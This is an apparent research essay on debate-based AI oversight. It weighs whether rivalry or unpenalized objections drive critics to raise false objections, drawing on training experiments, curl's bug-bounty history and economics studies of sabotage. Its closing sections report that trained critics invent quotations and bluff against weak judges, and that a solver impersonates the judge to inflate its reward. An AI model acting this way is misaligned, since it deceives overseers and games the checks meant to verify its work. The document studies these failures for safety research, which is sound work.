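In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on this protocol. Both roles started from a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, very small by current standards. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Training lasted up to 100 rounds. The estimator updated every round to reduce the squared gap between its probabilities and the truth, and the prover every fifth round to increase its reward.

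Guan and Hou's measurements suggest that their prover did not learn to exploit anything, although they write in their abstract that the models fell into degenerate strategies, exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly moved from that of the original model. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 without a clear trend. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed to improve steadily. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 0.5.

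Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach, though they also list small models, short debates and noisy verdicts among the likely causes. They did not measure obfuscation, and they say their results don't refute the protocol. The experiment provides even less evidence about whether rivalry makes critics dishonest, because the estimator wasn't competing. They trained it to meet an absolute standard, the accuracy of its probabilities, and it gained nothing when the prover lost.

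## The case that unchecked objections, not rivalry, are the cause

A critic can have a reason to raise spurious objections even without a rival. Suppose a developer gives a critic one point for each objection the judge upholds, regardless of the solver's reward, and no penalty for objections that fail. If the judge sometimes upholds false objections, the critic does best by objecting to every answer, including the correct ones. On this view, spurious objections appear wherever a false objection can succeed and carries no penalty. Constant-sum debates usually meet both conditions, so people can easily mistake rivalry for the cause.

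### When a false objection pays

Let t be the probability that the judge upholds a true objection, f the probability that it upholds a false one, and u the probability that it rejects a correct answer that nobody has challenged. (In the earlier model of sabotage, t and f stood for amounts of objections, not probabilities.)

Under a constant-sum reward, a critic facing a correct answer has an expected reward of u if it stays silent and f if it attacks, so it gains by attacking whenever f exceeds u. For example, suppose the critic gets one point when the judge rejects an answer. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of unchallenged correct answers and 30% of those the critic attacks, each attack raises the critic's expected reward by 0.25 points. A weak objection could make the judge more confident in the answer and push f below u, but otherwise attacking doesn't lower the critic's expected reward.

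Now suppose the critic receives 1 for an upheld objection, loses L for a rejected one and gets 0 for staying silent. A false objection earns f − (1 − f)L on average and a true one earns t − (1 − t)L. False objections therefore lose reward, and true ones still gain it, when

f/(1 − f) < L < t/(1 − t)

Such a penalty exists only if t exceeds f, meaning the judge is more likely to uphold a true objection than a false one. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, any penalty between 0.43 and 4 works. If the judge is easier to fool, with t = 0.7 and f = 0.6, the penalty must be between 1.5 and 2.33. Choosing L = 2 for this second judge would deter false objections at first, but they would become worth raising again once the critic learned to win with more than two-thirds of them. If it won with 70%, false objections would succeed as often as true ones, and no penalty would work.

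The solver's reward doesn't appear in this calculation. A developer can also keep the rivalry and penalize rejected objections. Suppose the critic still earns the share of votes against the solver, but loses c whenever the judge rejects its objection. Attacking a correct answer then earns f − (1 − f)c, compared with u for silence. With f = 0.3 and u = 0.05, any c above 0.36 makes silence the better choice, even though the critic still gains when the solver loses.

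Critics are rarely certain that an answer is right or wrong. If a critic thinks an answer is wrong with probability p, it expects the judge to uphold an objection with probability pt + (1 − p)f. At L = 1, the critic breaks even when this probability is one half. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, that gives 0.3 + 0.5p = 0.5, or p = 0.4, so the critic objects once it thinks the answer is at least 40% likely to be wrong. If it is well calibrated, 60% of the answers it objects to exactly at that threshold will be correct, so it will raise false objections without bluffing.

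As the solver improves, the critic has little left to attack except correct answers, and the threshold helps with this. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the critic starts out thinking an answer is 10% likely to be wrong, and objects only if something in the answer raises that estimate to 40%. But if the solver is right only half the time, the critic can object to every answer without reading it, win 55% of the time and earn an average of 0.1 points per answer. Raising L above about 1.22 prevents this, but the critic then also stays silent about answers it has read and considers 45% likely to be wrong.

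### Critics that are free to agree

Many debate designs require the critic to attack. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, an updated account of their experiments with untrained critics, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the solver. The critic read the solver's solution and declared whether it agreed. After some rebuttals, a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the team also tested one-sided advocacy, in which the solver defended its answer unopposed, and a condition in which the judge saw only the answer.

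The tasks were programming problems, olympiad mathematics and logic puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from a few example grids. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and wrong answers. If 61% of answers were correct, a judge that approved every answer would score only 0.38.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Answer alone | One-sided advocacy | Debate |
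|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
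| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate clearly beat one-sided advocacy in five of the eight rows, raising balanced accuracy by 5.8 to 14.3 percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Debate made no reliable difference for the smaller Qwen models on either task or for gpt-oss on code. For gpt-oss on maths, the solver's advocacy had lowered the judge's accuracy, and adding the critic only restored it to what the judge achieved with the answer alone.

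Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers, and false rejections did not become more common. The critics objected to few correct answers, from about 1% for Gemini on logic puzzles to about 16% for the smaller Qwen model on code. Under the instructions for the coding debates, the critic would lose if it disagreed with a solution that the judge found correct. The low objection rates are what one would hope to see from critics that can agree and can lose by objecting. But nobody trained these models on the outcome of the debates, so the penalty existed only in the instructions.

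Julian Michael, who has worked on adversarial debate, commented that the setup sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than a debate, and that oversight research needs to test the adversarial version. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial and described a reward they want to use in training, under which one side gains and the other loses if they disagree, both lose if they agree and are wrong, and neither gets anything if they agree and are right.

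If each gain or loss is one point and the judge's verdict settles who is wrong, this amounts to L = 1 with an extra penalty for overlooking mistakes. A critic facing a correct answer expects 2f − 1 points from attacking it and −u from agreeing, where u is the share of unchallenged correct answers that the judge wrongly rejects. With f = 0.3, the critic would attack only if u were above 40%. On code and logic, the judges in these experiments rejected between about 5% and 35% of correct answers when they saw the answer alone.

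### Did the judges check?

A penalty for failed objections works only if the judge can tell true objections from false ones. The team had another AI model read samples of the judges' reasoning on code and logic and label whether each judge did any checking of its own, such as tracing a program on a new input. The three judges that gained from debate did their own checking in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts after full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% after one-sided advocacy but in only 31% when a critic took part, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. Nobody has checked the labels by hand, but the drop for gpt-oss is large.

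In one debate, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge dismissed the objection with 99% confidence, citing a special case for zero that the program did not contain.

Judges that write out a check may still follow the critic. On the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it correctly identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain some of the gap, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critic's view. If so, t and f are close together, and a penalty that deters false objections will also deter many true ones.

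Rebuttals did little to help judges. For the stronger models, judges who saw only the critic's opening did as well as judges who saw the full exchange. In one coding debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that lowered a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The solver pointed out the missing step, and the critic repeated the same trace. These results only weakly support the hope that replies will expose most false objections, though a critic in training might learn from losing such exchanges.

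False objections were more common on code than on logic puzzles. The team's explanation is that a made-up program trace looks plausible to a judge that can't run the program, while a made-up rule for a puzzle has to fit several visible examples. This fits the idea that spurious objections are more common where nobody can check them. However, these critics had not been trained with rewards for sounding plausible, and the team tested different models on the two tasks.

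Running the program would not always show whether an objection was sound, either. The team abandoned one popular set of coding tasks after an AI reviewer flagged problems in 57% of them. One task asked for a series of dates that included both ends of a range. From 1 to 10 January, that makes ten dates, but the test required nine. A critic could win by truthfully saying that a correct program would fail the test.

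### Bug bounties and the curl project

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws in software, are a human example of rewards without ranking. In *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, Daniel Stenberg, founder of the data-transfer program curl, counted 520 reports to its bounty. Of these, 78 described confirmed vulnerabilities and 104 described ordinary bugs. The other 338, about two-thirds, had found neither, and Stenberg had marked only 11 reports as "AI slop", meaning careless machine-written text. Unfounded reports were therefore common before AI had much to do with them.

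AI has made spurious bug reports much quicker to write. A reporter with a one-in-fifty chance of winning a $500 bounty for an imaginary flaw gains on average only if the report takes less than $10 worth of time to write. Inventing a convincing flaw by hand would usually take longer than that. With a language model, Stenberg said in a talk, people can ask for a security problem to report "at almost zero cost".

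*Death by a thousand slops* (2025) reported that, by July 2025, about 20% of the year's security submissions to curl were AI slop and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The project was then receiving about two reports a week. *Daniel's week* of December 20, 2025 recorded twelve reports in one week, none of them confirmed. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reported that seven arrived within sixteen hours the next month.

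Stenberg tried several ways to discourage bad reports. LWN, a news site covering free software, reports that curl began requiring reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In terms of the payoff conditions, the project could never make L large enough for people who were free to leave. Developers training a critic have an easier job, because the critic can't avoid a penalty that is part of its reward.

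Curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026, blaming "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. At the same time, it moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports, to GitHub. Submissions fell, though some slop had already reached the new inbox, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of February 12, 2026. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wondered whether the change of platform had caused part of the decline. Curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without offering money.

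Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but the slop did not return. By 22 April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, about the same as before the flood of AI reports. Almost every report now involved AI, and most were good. Developers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Those projects had not all ended a bounty in February, so better AI tools probably account for much of the improvement. Ending the bounty may also have driven off people who were guessing, but curl's experience doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that.

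The remaining problem was volume. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, a break that *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls possibly the project's best decision in a long while. They also became stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Since 26 October, they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity problems in public so that others can help assess them. A penalty for false accusations doesn't reduce the time it takes to check accurate ones.

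### What cheap accusations don't explain

Some false accusations are made without any reward for making them. In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a free scanning service run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and following the advice in the last one would have created the flaw it described. Curl had asked for the scan and paid no bounty for the findings. The same service had also found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, so its reports had value, but it was too quick to classify bugs as vulnerabilities.

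The critic that misread the counter made a similar mistake. No reward had taught it to invent that trace, and removing a reward would not have prevented it. A penalty during training might still help by teaching the critic to check its work or stay silent when unsure, but that would correct poor judgement rather than remove a motive to deceive.

Another difficulty is that the payoff conditions treat t and f as fixed, while a critic like the one Kenton and colleagues trained to win can raise f by learning what the judge tends to believe. Some systems verify objections during training to keep f low, but the conditions don't show whether competition makes a critic learn to bluff faster than a plain bounty would.

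The view also doesn't cover sabotage that involves no objection, such as marking a rival down in a peer ranking or interfering with its task through a shared tool. A penalty for failed objections can't deter either of these.

The two explanations make different predictions about the prize spread. If a developer doubles both the reward for a successful objection and the penalty for a failed one, the break-even conditions stay the same, so a critic that had no reason to bluff before still has none. In the economists' model, by contrast, a wider spread produces more sabotage once sabotage is worthwhile. Neither Elasky and colleagues' experiments nor curl's bounty can test this, because neither varied how much people or models stood to gain from beating someone else.

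## What people do when they are paid by rank

Economists have varied how much people gain by beating each other and measured how much they cheat. Curl's bounty and the experiments with untrained critics can't provide this kind of test. Most of the economists' tests use students in laboratories, because saboteurs in real workplaces hide what they do.

### Marking down other people's envelopes

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, ran the experiment that most resembles a group of models grading each other. They had 160 students, in groups of eight, spend half an hour filling in and printing form letters and putting them in envelopes they addressed by hand. Each student then counted the envelopes in the other seven boxes and rated the quality of one envelope from each box between 0 and 1. One of the experimenters, acting as supervisor, did the same. Later,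 a US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the result counted and rated all the envelopes, which gave the experimenters a standard for judging who had misreported.

A student's output was the number of envelopes multiplied by their quality. Half the students earned a piece rate of $1 per unit of output. The other half competed in tournaments, where they earned the same $1 per unit and the student with the highest output in the group won a $25 bonus. In half the tournaments, only the supervisor's figures counted. In the rest, output was the average of eight assessments, one from the supervisor and seven from rivals.

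| Pay scheme | Envelopes made | Output, by the letter carrier's figures | Output, by the other students' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, supervisor's figures count | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, rivals' figures count too | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When the supervisor alone decided the winner, the bonus led each student to make about one more envelope. When rivals' figures also counted, students marked each other down by two units on average and made fewer envelopes than students with no bonus to compete for.

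Nobody could touch anyone else's envelopes, so those two units were missing only on paper. Actual output, however, was about 2.5 envelopes per student lower than in the other tournament. In the tournament that used rivals' figures, only 60% of students said they had expected the others to report their output correctly, compared with almost 90% across the whole experiment. Once Carpenter and colleagues took this expectation into account, output was no longer lower than under the piece rate. They conclude that students worked less because they expected sabotage. However, students answered the question about their expectations at the end of the session, so some who had worked little may have been looking for an excuse.

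The simplest form of the economists' contest model doesn't predict this drop, because it assumes, as in the earlier worked example, that sabotage takes the same amount off a worker's output however hard that worker tries. An extra unit of effort is then worth as much as before. The students, however, systematically undercounted only rivals who had made more envelopes than they had, and the team estimates that they reported a lead of four envelopes as a lead of three. They also marked down the quality of a rival's work more severely the further ahead the rival was. An extra envelope therefore earned a leading student less than it should have, which gave that student a good reason to make fewer.

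Still, most students lied much less than they could have. The most profitable strategy was to report zero for every rival. Because each assessment made up an eighth of the average, a zero for a typical rival lowered that rival's score by about 1.2 units. This was roughly as much as the bonus added to a student's real output in the other tournament, and it took no work. Yet out of about 280 counts, only nine were zeros, and almost half were correct. Students were more willing to underrate quality, where a low mark is easier to justify. Even when a rival had made the same number of envelopes, they rated the quality about 0.19 too low on average.

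Students also marked each other down by about one unit in the tournament where only the supervisor's figures counted, although this could not affect anyone's pay. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to an emotional response to competition, which they estimate explains 47% of the marking down in the other tournament. The estimate is rough, because the one-unit difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.09).

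Students in the experiment did not sabotage each other just because they could lie unchecked, but did once there was also a prize for coming first. In half of the piece-rate groups, the figures students gave for each other's work counted towards pay as in the tournament, and nobody checked them. Those students did not mark each other down, and if anything were slightly generous. But a low mark earned them nothing, and Carpenter and colleagues did not test paying raters for every fault they report, as a bug bounty does.

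### Wider prizes and the word "sabotage"

For *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch had 336 students choose effort and sabotage as numbers with known costs, which let the researchers compare the choices directly with theory. In each group, one student played the employer and three played workers for 30 rounds. The employer chose how much to pay in total and how much more the winner would get than each of the two losers, from 0 to 192 points. Each worker then chose an effort between 0 and 100 and a level of sabotage between 0 and 50. Each unit of sabotage reduced each rival's output by one unit, and sabotage cost three and a half times as much as the same amount of effort.

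| Change for every 100 points of prize spread | Theory | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | +29 | +11 |
| Sabotage | +8 | +4 |
| Output per worker | +13 | +3 |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize spread, as Lazear predicted, but by less than the theory implies. Effort fell further short of the prediction than sabotage did. Because each worker had two rivals who could sabotage them, the extra sabotage cancelled most of the extra effort, and employers gained little from widening the spread.

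Workers also sabotaged each other under a fixed wage, when sabotage lost them points and gained them none. In the main version of the experiment, they chose an average of 5.7 units under a fixed wage, compared with 11.0 in tournaments. The comparison is imperfect because employers chose the contracts and may have chosen fixed wages for groups that were already behaving differently. But like Carpenter's estimate, it suggests that roughly half of the sabotage in a human contest may have little to do with the prize.

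The instructions for that version avoided loaded words and asked workers to choose "two numbers A and B". In another version, Harbring and Irlenbusch described the groups as employers and employees and called the second number "sabotage". Average sabotage then fell from 9.5 to 7.1. The fall was largest under fixed wages, from 5.7 to 2.3. In tournaments, sabotage fell from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could be chance, though an analysis of all the contracts together finds a clear reduction. The word "sabotage" seems to have discouraged workers more when they had nothing to gain from harming others than when they could profit from it.

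Letting the employer and workers message each other had a larger effect, cutting average sabotage from 9.5 to 4.4. Much of the drop came from groups agreeing on fixed wages, which employers chose in 60% of rounds, up from 29% without messages. In the last round, when nobody had future cooperation to protect, communication no longer affected sabotage.

Employers seemed to understand the danger of sabotage. They chose tournaments in about 59% of rounds when it was possible and in about 85% when it wasn't. Harbring and Irlenbusch also describe an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Huffman in which workers could destroy a rival's entire output. Employers offered smaller prize spreads when workers had this option, and workers used it less when spreads were small.

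In earlier experiments, published in 2005 and 2008, Harbring and Irlenbusch varied the number of contestants and the share of them who won a prize. A balance of winners and losers seemed to encourage productive work, but the number of contestants made almost no difference. The second result may not count against Konrad's claim that sabotage is a problem of small numbers, because sabotage in these experiments hit every rival at once, and in Münster's theory adding contestants doesn't reduce sabotage of that kind. Contestants who have to attack rivals one at a time might behave differently.

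### Reviewers who compete with authors

Scientists also judge rivals' work when they review each other's papers. *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) reports an experiment on how competition affects this kind of review. Its 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round, they scored three other participants' pictures from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores were displayed and earned money for their artists. In one condition, every displayed picture earned a fixed amount. In the other, the successful artists shared the reward, so each accepted picture left less for the rest.

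The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, written by one of the researchers, reports that a number of reviewers in the competitive condition deliberately gave low scores to pictures competing with their own for the same exhibition. Reviewers also agreed with each other less. To find out whether reviewers had become stricter or just less fair, the team collected 23,627 ratings of the pictures from 620 people outside the experiment. Reviewers rejected more pictures under competition, but the displayed pictures were no better on average because reviewers also rejected more of the good ones.

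This is the human equivalent of a false rejection, and the reward that produced it was not strictly a ranking. Any number of pictures could go on display, but one person's success reduced another's reward, and that was enough. Competition also made the pictures more varied and innovative, although the outside raters did not find them significantly more creative on average.

*Peer Evaluation Tournaments* (Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert, 2023) reports the most encouraging result for peer judgement. In groups of five, 140 participants in Gothenburg had three minutes to list unusual uses for a piece of paper. Each then scored all five lists, including their own, from 0 to 10. The person with the highest total in each group won 500 Swedish kronor (about $50), and the others got 50 kronor. Participants learned how the scoring worked only after they had finished writing, so the prospect of unfair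 scores couldn't have discouraged them from trying.

A purely selfish player would give their own list 10 and the other four 0. If everybody did this, all five totals would be 10 and the winner would be random. Only 8 of the 140 players scored the lists this way. The researchers also scored each player objectively on how many ideas they had and how varied and rare those ideas were. The best player by this measure won 38% of the time and the second best 30%, while the worst never won. If winners had been picked at random, each player would have won 20% of the time.

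People still cheated. On average, they overrated themselves and underrated their rivals relative to the objective measure, and the best player lost most of the contests. Some of this bias may have been honest overconfidence or a difference in taste, so it may be a poor measure of dishonesty.

To explain why people hold back, Dufwenberg and colleagues suppose that they dislike being thought cheats. In their model, the winner's payoff is

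1 − θ · p · x

where 1 is the value of the prize, p is the probability that the others think the winner cheated, x is how much the winner had to exaggerate to win, and θ is how much the winner minds. Better players need to exaggerate less, so the model predicts that they will win more often even though everyone sometimes cheats. It also predicts more cheating when quality is hard to judge, because the others can't then be sure that anyone has cheated and p is lower.

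Before scoring anyone, half the players learned that everyone in their group would see the objective scores at the end, though these scores had no effect on who won. The typical amount of cheating was lower in these groups, but the evidence is weak, with p-values of 0.06 on one test and 0.25 on another. Görlitz and Sels (2025), in *Gender Differences in Performance Evaluations*, looked more closely at what appears to be the same experiment. Without the objective scores, men scored themselves 4.6 points above their average rival, and women 2.2 points above. When players knew the objective scores would be shown, the difference between men and women disappeared, while women's scoring hardly changed.

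People may also refrain from sabotage because rivals can reciprocate. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* describes a game in which 50 members of research laboratories submitted solutions to problems and reviewed each other's. Under open review, each solution a player accepted made their own next submission 2% more likely to be accepted. Under closed review, being helpful brought no such benefit. Open review can therefore restrain sabotage, but an overseer would also worry about reviewers colluding by accepting each other's work in return for favours. Across both versions of the game, 39% of the solutions that reviewers rejected were correct.

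### Sabotage for rank alone

Some people will pay to sabotage others when the only thing to gain is a better rank. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) paid 585 students in France a flat wage of about one euro per two-minute period for the dull task of turning numbers into letters with a key. The students worked for ten periods, in groups of three that changed every period. They could do as little as they liked, and they had magazines on their desks to read instead.

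Students who never saw how the others were doing solved an average of 23.2 items per period. Those who saw their group's ranking solved 28.8, even though the ranking had no effect on pay. In a third version, students who had seen the ranking could change it by paying five cents for each point they took off a rival's score. About 7% did so in a given period, and 35% did so at least once. When the computer also awarded the top student a gold medal and the bottom one a donkey hat, these figures rose to 14% and 51%.

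The students mostly attacked whoever was tied with them or directly above them. Those who had lost points in one period were more likely to take points off somebody in the next, even though the groups had changed and their target was probably not the person who had attacked them. The students were less likely to attack when everyone in the group came from the same school.

This sabotage removed only about 0.4 points from the average score. Even before that deduction, students in these groups had solved 3.3 fewer items than those who saw a ranking that nobody could tamper with, so most of the loss again came from people working less. Pay can't explain the drop, because students were paid the same however much they did. Charness and colleagues think the hostile environment demotivated them. The students who sabotaged others tended to work harder, and those who never did had the lowest output.

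In another version, students could pay to raise their own scores instead of lowering other people's. About 15% did so in any given period, a larger share than bought sabotage. Students in these groups solved an average of 28.1 items before any purchases, almost as many as in the groups with an honest ranking. Those who never bought points ended with lower scores than those who did. On average, the chance to inflate one's own score seems to have discouraged work much less than the chance to lower a rival's.

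Knowing exactly where they stood made little difference to whether students sabotaged their rivals. When they could see rivals' scores only to within two points, 17.5% bought sabotage in a given period, compared with 13.75% in the matching version with exact scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Permitted but Unauthorized* lists being able to see that one is losing as a condition for sabotage among AI agents, and for these students a rough idea of the scores was enough.

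### At work and in football

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. Drago and Garvey (1998) asked workers in Australian manufacturing how willing their colleagues were to help each other, and found less help where promotion incentives were strong. Harbring and Irlenbusch, who summarise the study, note that the workers had no particular reason to answer truthfully and that a company's culture could also explain the pattern. Besides, workers who help less may be spending more time on their own jobs, which isn't sabotage.

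Football provides a better comparison, because the rules changed while the teams stayed the same. Teams used to earn two points for a win and one for a draw, so every match was constant-sum, with two points to divide. The authorities then raised a win to three points, which doubled the gap between winning and drawing. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared matches under the new rule with matches the same teams were playing at the time in another competition, where the rewards had not changed. Teams responded to the larger reward for winning by using more forwards and taking more shots, but they also used more defenders and received more yellow cards, which referees give for fouls and other misconduct. According to Carpenter and colleagues' summary, the overall number of goals did not change.

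Defending is a debatable measure of sabotage because it is a legitimate part of football and can require great skill. Objecting in a debate is similar, since the overseer sometimes wants one side to stop the other from scoring. Yellow cards are closer to spurious objections, but Harbring and Irlenbusch's summary doesn't separate their contribution to the result from that of defending.

The studies agree more on the direction of these effects than on their size. Chowdhury and Gürtler concluded in their 2015 survey that most sabotage is aimed at the most able contestant and that the possibility of sabotage reduces productive effort. Carpenter's and Charness's experiments fit both conclusions fairly well, although Charness's students targeted the person just above them more than they targeted the top performer. Dufwenberg and colleagues point out that none of the experiments they reviewed found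 much complete sabotage, even when it would have paid very well. Findings also differ on whether men sabotage more than women. Görlitz and Sels cite two laboratory studies and a field experiment in a call centre in which they did, and another laboratory study that found no difference.

### What carries over to models

A model in training faces few of the deterrents that people face. It may still start out honest, because developers usually train models to be honest before they put them in a contest. But further training on the contest can weaken that honesty, whereas a person who dislikes lying will usually still dislike it after a lie has been rewarded.

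Suppose a model starts out like Carpenter's students and reports zero for a rival in 3% of its attempts. Those attempts will place it higher, on average, than its honest ones, so training will make them more common. People don't seem to learn this way, at least not over a couple of hours. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, sabotage fell slightly over 30 rounds.

Training can gradually lower a model's quality marks even if the model is so honest that it never reports a zero at first. Training can't reinforce a zero the model never gives, but a mark that is slightly too harsh also earns a little more reward than a fair one.

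None of this applies when a developer tells a model to compete but doesn't train it on the result. Such a model is more like a student in a single session, and any honesty it already had is more likely to last. It might also copy human habits that no reward has taught it, such as taking revenge or attacking a rival for a medal, because it learned to write from text by people who do these things.

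The table separates the findings that follow from the payoffs from those that depend on human motives.

| What people did | Main source | Should training on the contest produce it in a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Marked rivals down when it helped them win | Payoffs | Yes, if the model can affect a rival's score |
| Attacked whoever was ahead of them | Mostly payoffs | Yes, in groups of three or more |
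| Worked less because leaders lost credit for extra work | Payoffs | Yes, since better answers earn less extra reward |
| Worked less under a flat wage because the group was hostile | Motives | No |
| Sabotaged for rank alone, or out of revenge | Motives | No, unless rank or revenge also brings reward |
| Sabotaged less when the instructions used the word | Motives | Perhaps at first, but training could wear it away |
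| Stopped far short of the most profitable lie | Motives | Perhaps at first, but training could wear it away |
| Cheated less when others would see the true scores | Motives | Only if exposure lowers the model's reward |

The effect of the prize spread is harder to classify. It follows from the payoffs, but it also depends on people weighing a larger prize against fixed costs, such as the points that Harbring and Irlenbusch charged for sabotage. Doubling a critic's whole reward doesn't change its best strategy, so a wider spread matters only if another part of the reward, such as a penalty for rejected objections, stays fixed.

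The judge in the earlier calculation upholds 30% of false objections and wrongly rejects 5% of unchallenged correct answers. If the critic earns one point when the judge rejects an answer and loses half a point when the judge rejects its objection, attacking a correct answer earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5, or −0.05 points on average. Staying silent earns 0.05, so the critic does better to stay silent. If the developer doubles the reward to two points and leaves the penalty unchanged, attacking earns 0.25 and silence earns 0.10, so the critic does better to raise the false objection.

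## What AI critics learn when they are trained to win

A critic that starts out honest can still learn to raise false objections if those objections win votes. Two experiments from 2026 trained critics against a judge long enough to test this, and in both the critics began to attack correct answers.

Earlier debate training couldn't have shown this. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to argue about short stories that the judge could read only through the debaters' quotations. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after this training, but not when the researchers trained a lone advocate instead. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so one side of every debate had to argue for a false one. In the 2026 experiments, the critic only had to say whether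 the solver was wrong, so it was free to agree with the solver.

### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and solved about two-thirds of the problems when it tried them itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run its judge was weaker than it was. The model acted as both solver and critic, and in both roles it could reason privately before writing anything the judge would see.

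For comparison, the team also trained one solver on the judge's verdicts without any critic and another on the true answers. The table gives the highest accuracy each reached on problems held back from training.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 0.726 |
| Judge's verdict after a debate | 0.747 |
| True answers | 0.773 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers, but the gap is small, so this amounts to two percentage points. After accuracy peaked, the solver trained without a critic became less accurate while its reward kept rising, whereas the solver trained with a critic stayed close to the peak. This matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy is at its highest, and so can't know when to stop training.

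Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled three runs without a critic and four debate runs that differed in word limit or prompt. The 45% figure is rough because only one run used the true answers.

To measure the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Write TP for the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN for the right answers it rejects, TN for the wrong answers it rejects and FP for the wrong answers it accepts. Then

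MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily. By 30% of the way through training, the solver was impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic in about 90% of its solutions, adding remarks that everyone had found the logic sound. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a real critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and the judge kept working through the algebra.

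### How the critic changed

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by late in training it rarely did. An honest critic would have conceded more often over time, because the solver was getting more problems right.

Neither a lack of ability nor the instructions explain the change. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for labelling solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. The default prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker", instructed it to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. An alternative prompt instructed the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution or, if it couldn't find a mistake, to point the judge to the part that most needed checking. Critics trained under either prompt ended up behaving the same way.

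The trained critic also pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. These complaints were often fair, and they were more persuasive than the quibbles over wording described earlier, which rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. But the judge was supposed to rule only on the final answer, so if that answer was right, even a true complaint about a missing step was spurious.

A second set of runs used a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to explain its verdict in fewer than fifty words. This judge was easy to sway, and the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solver or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Its valid criticisms were nearly always about copying mistakes.

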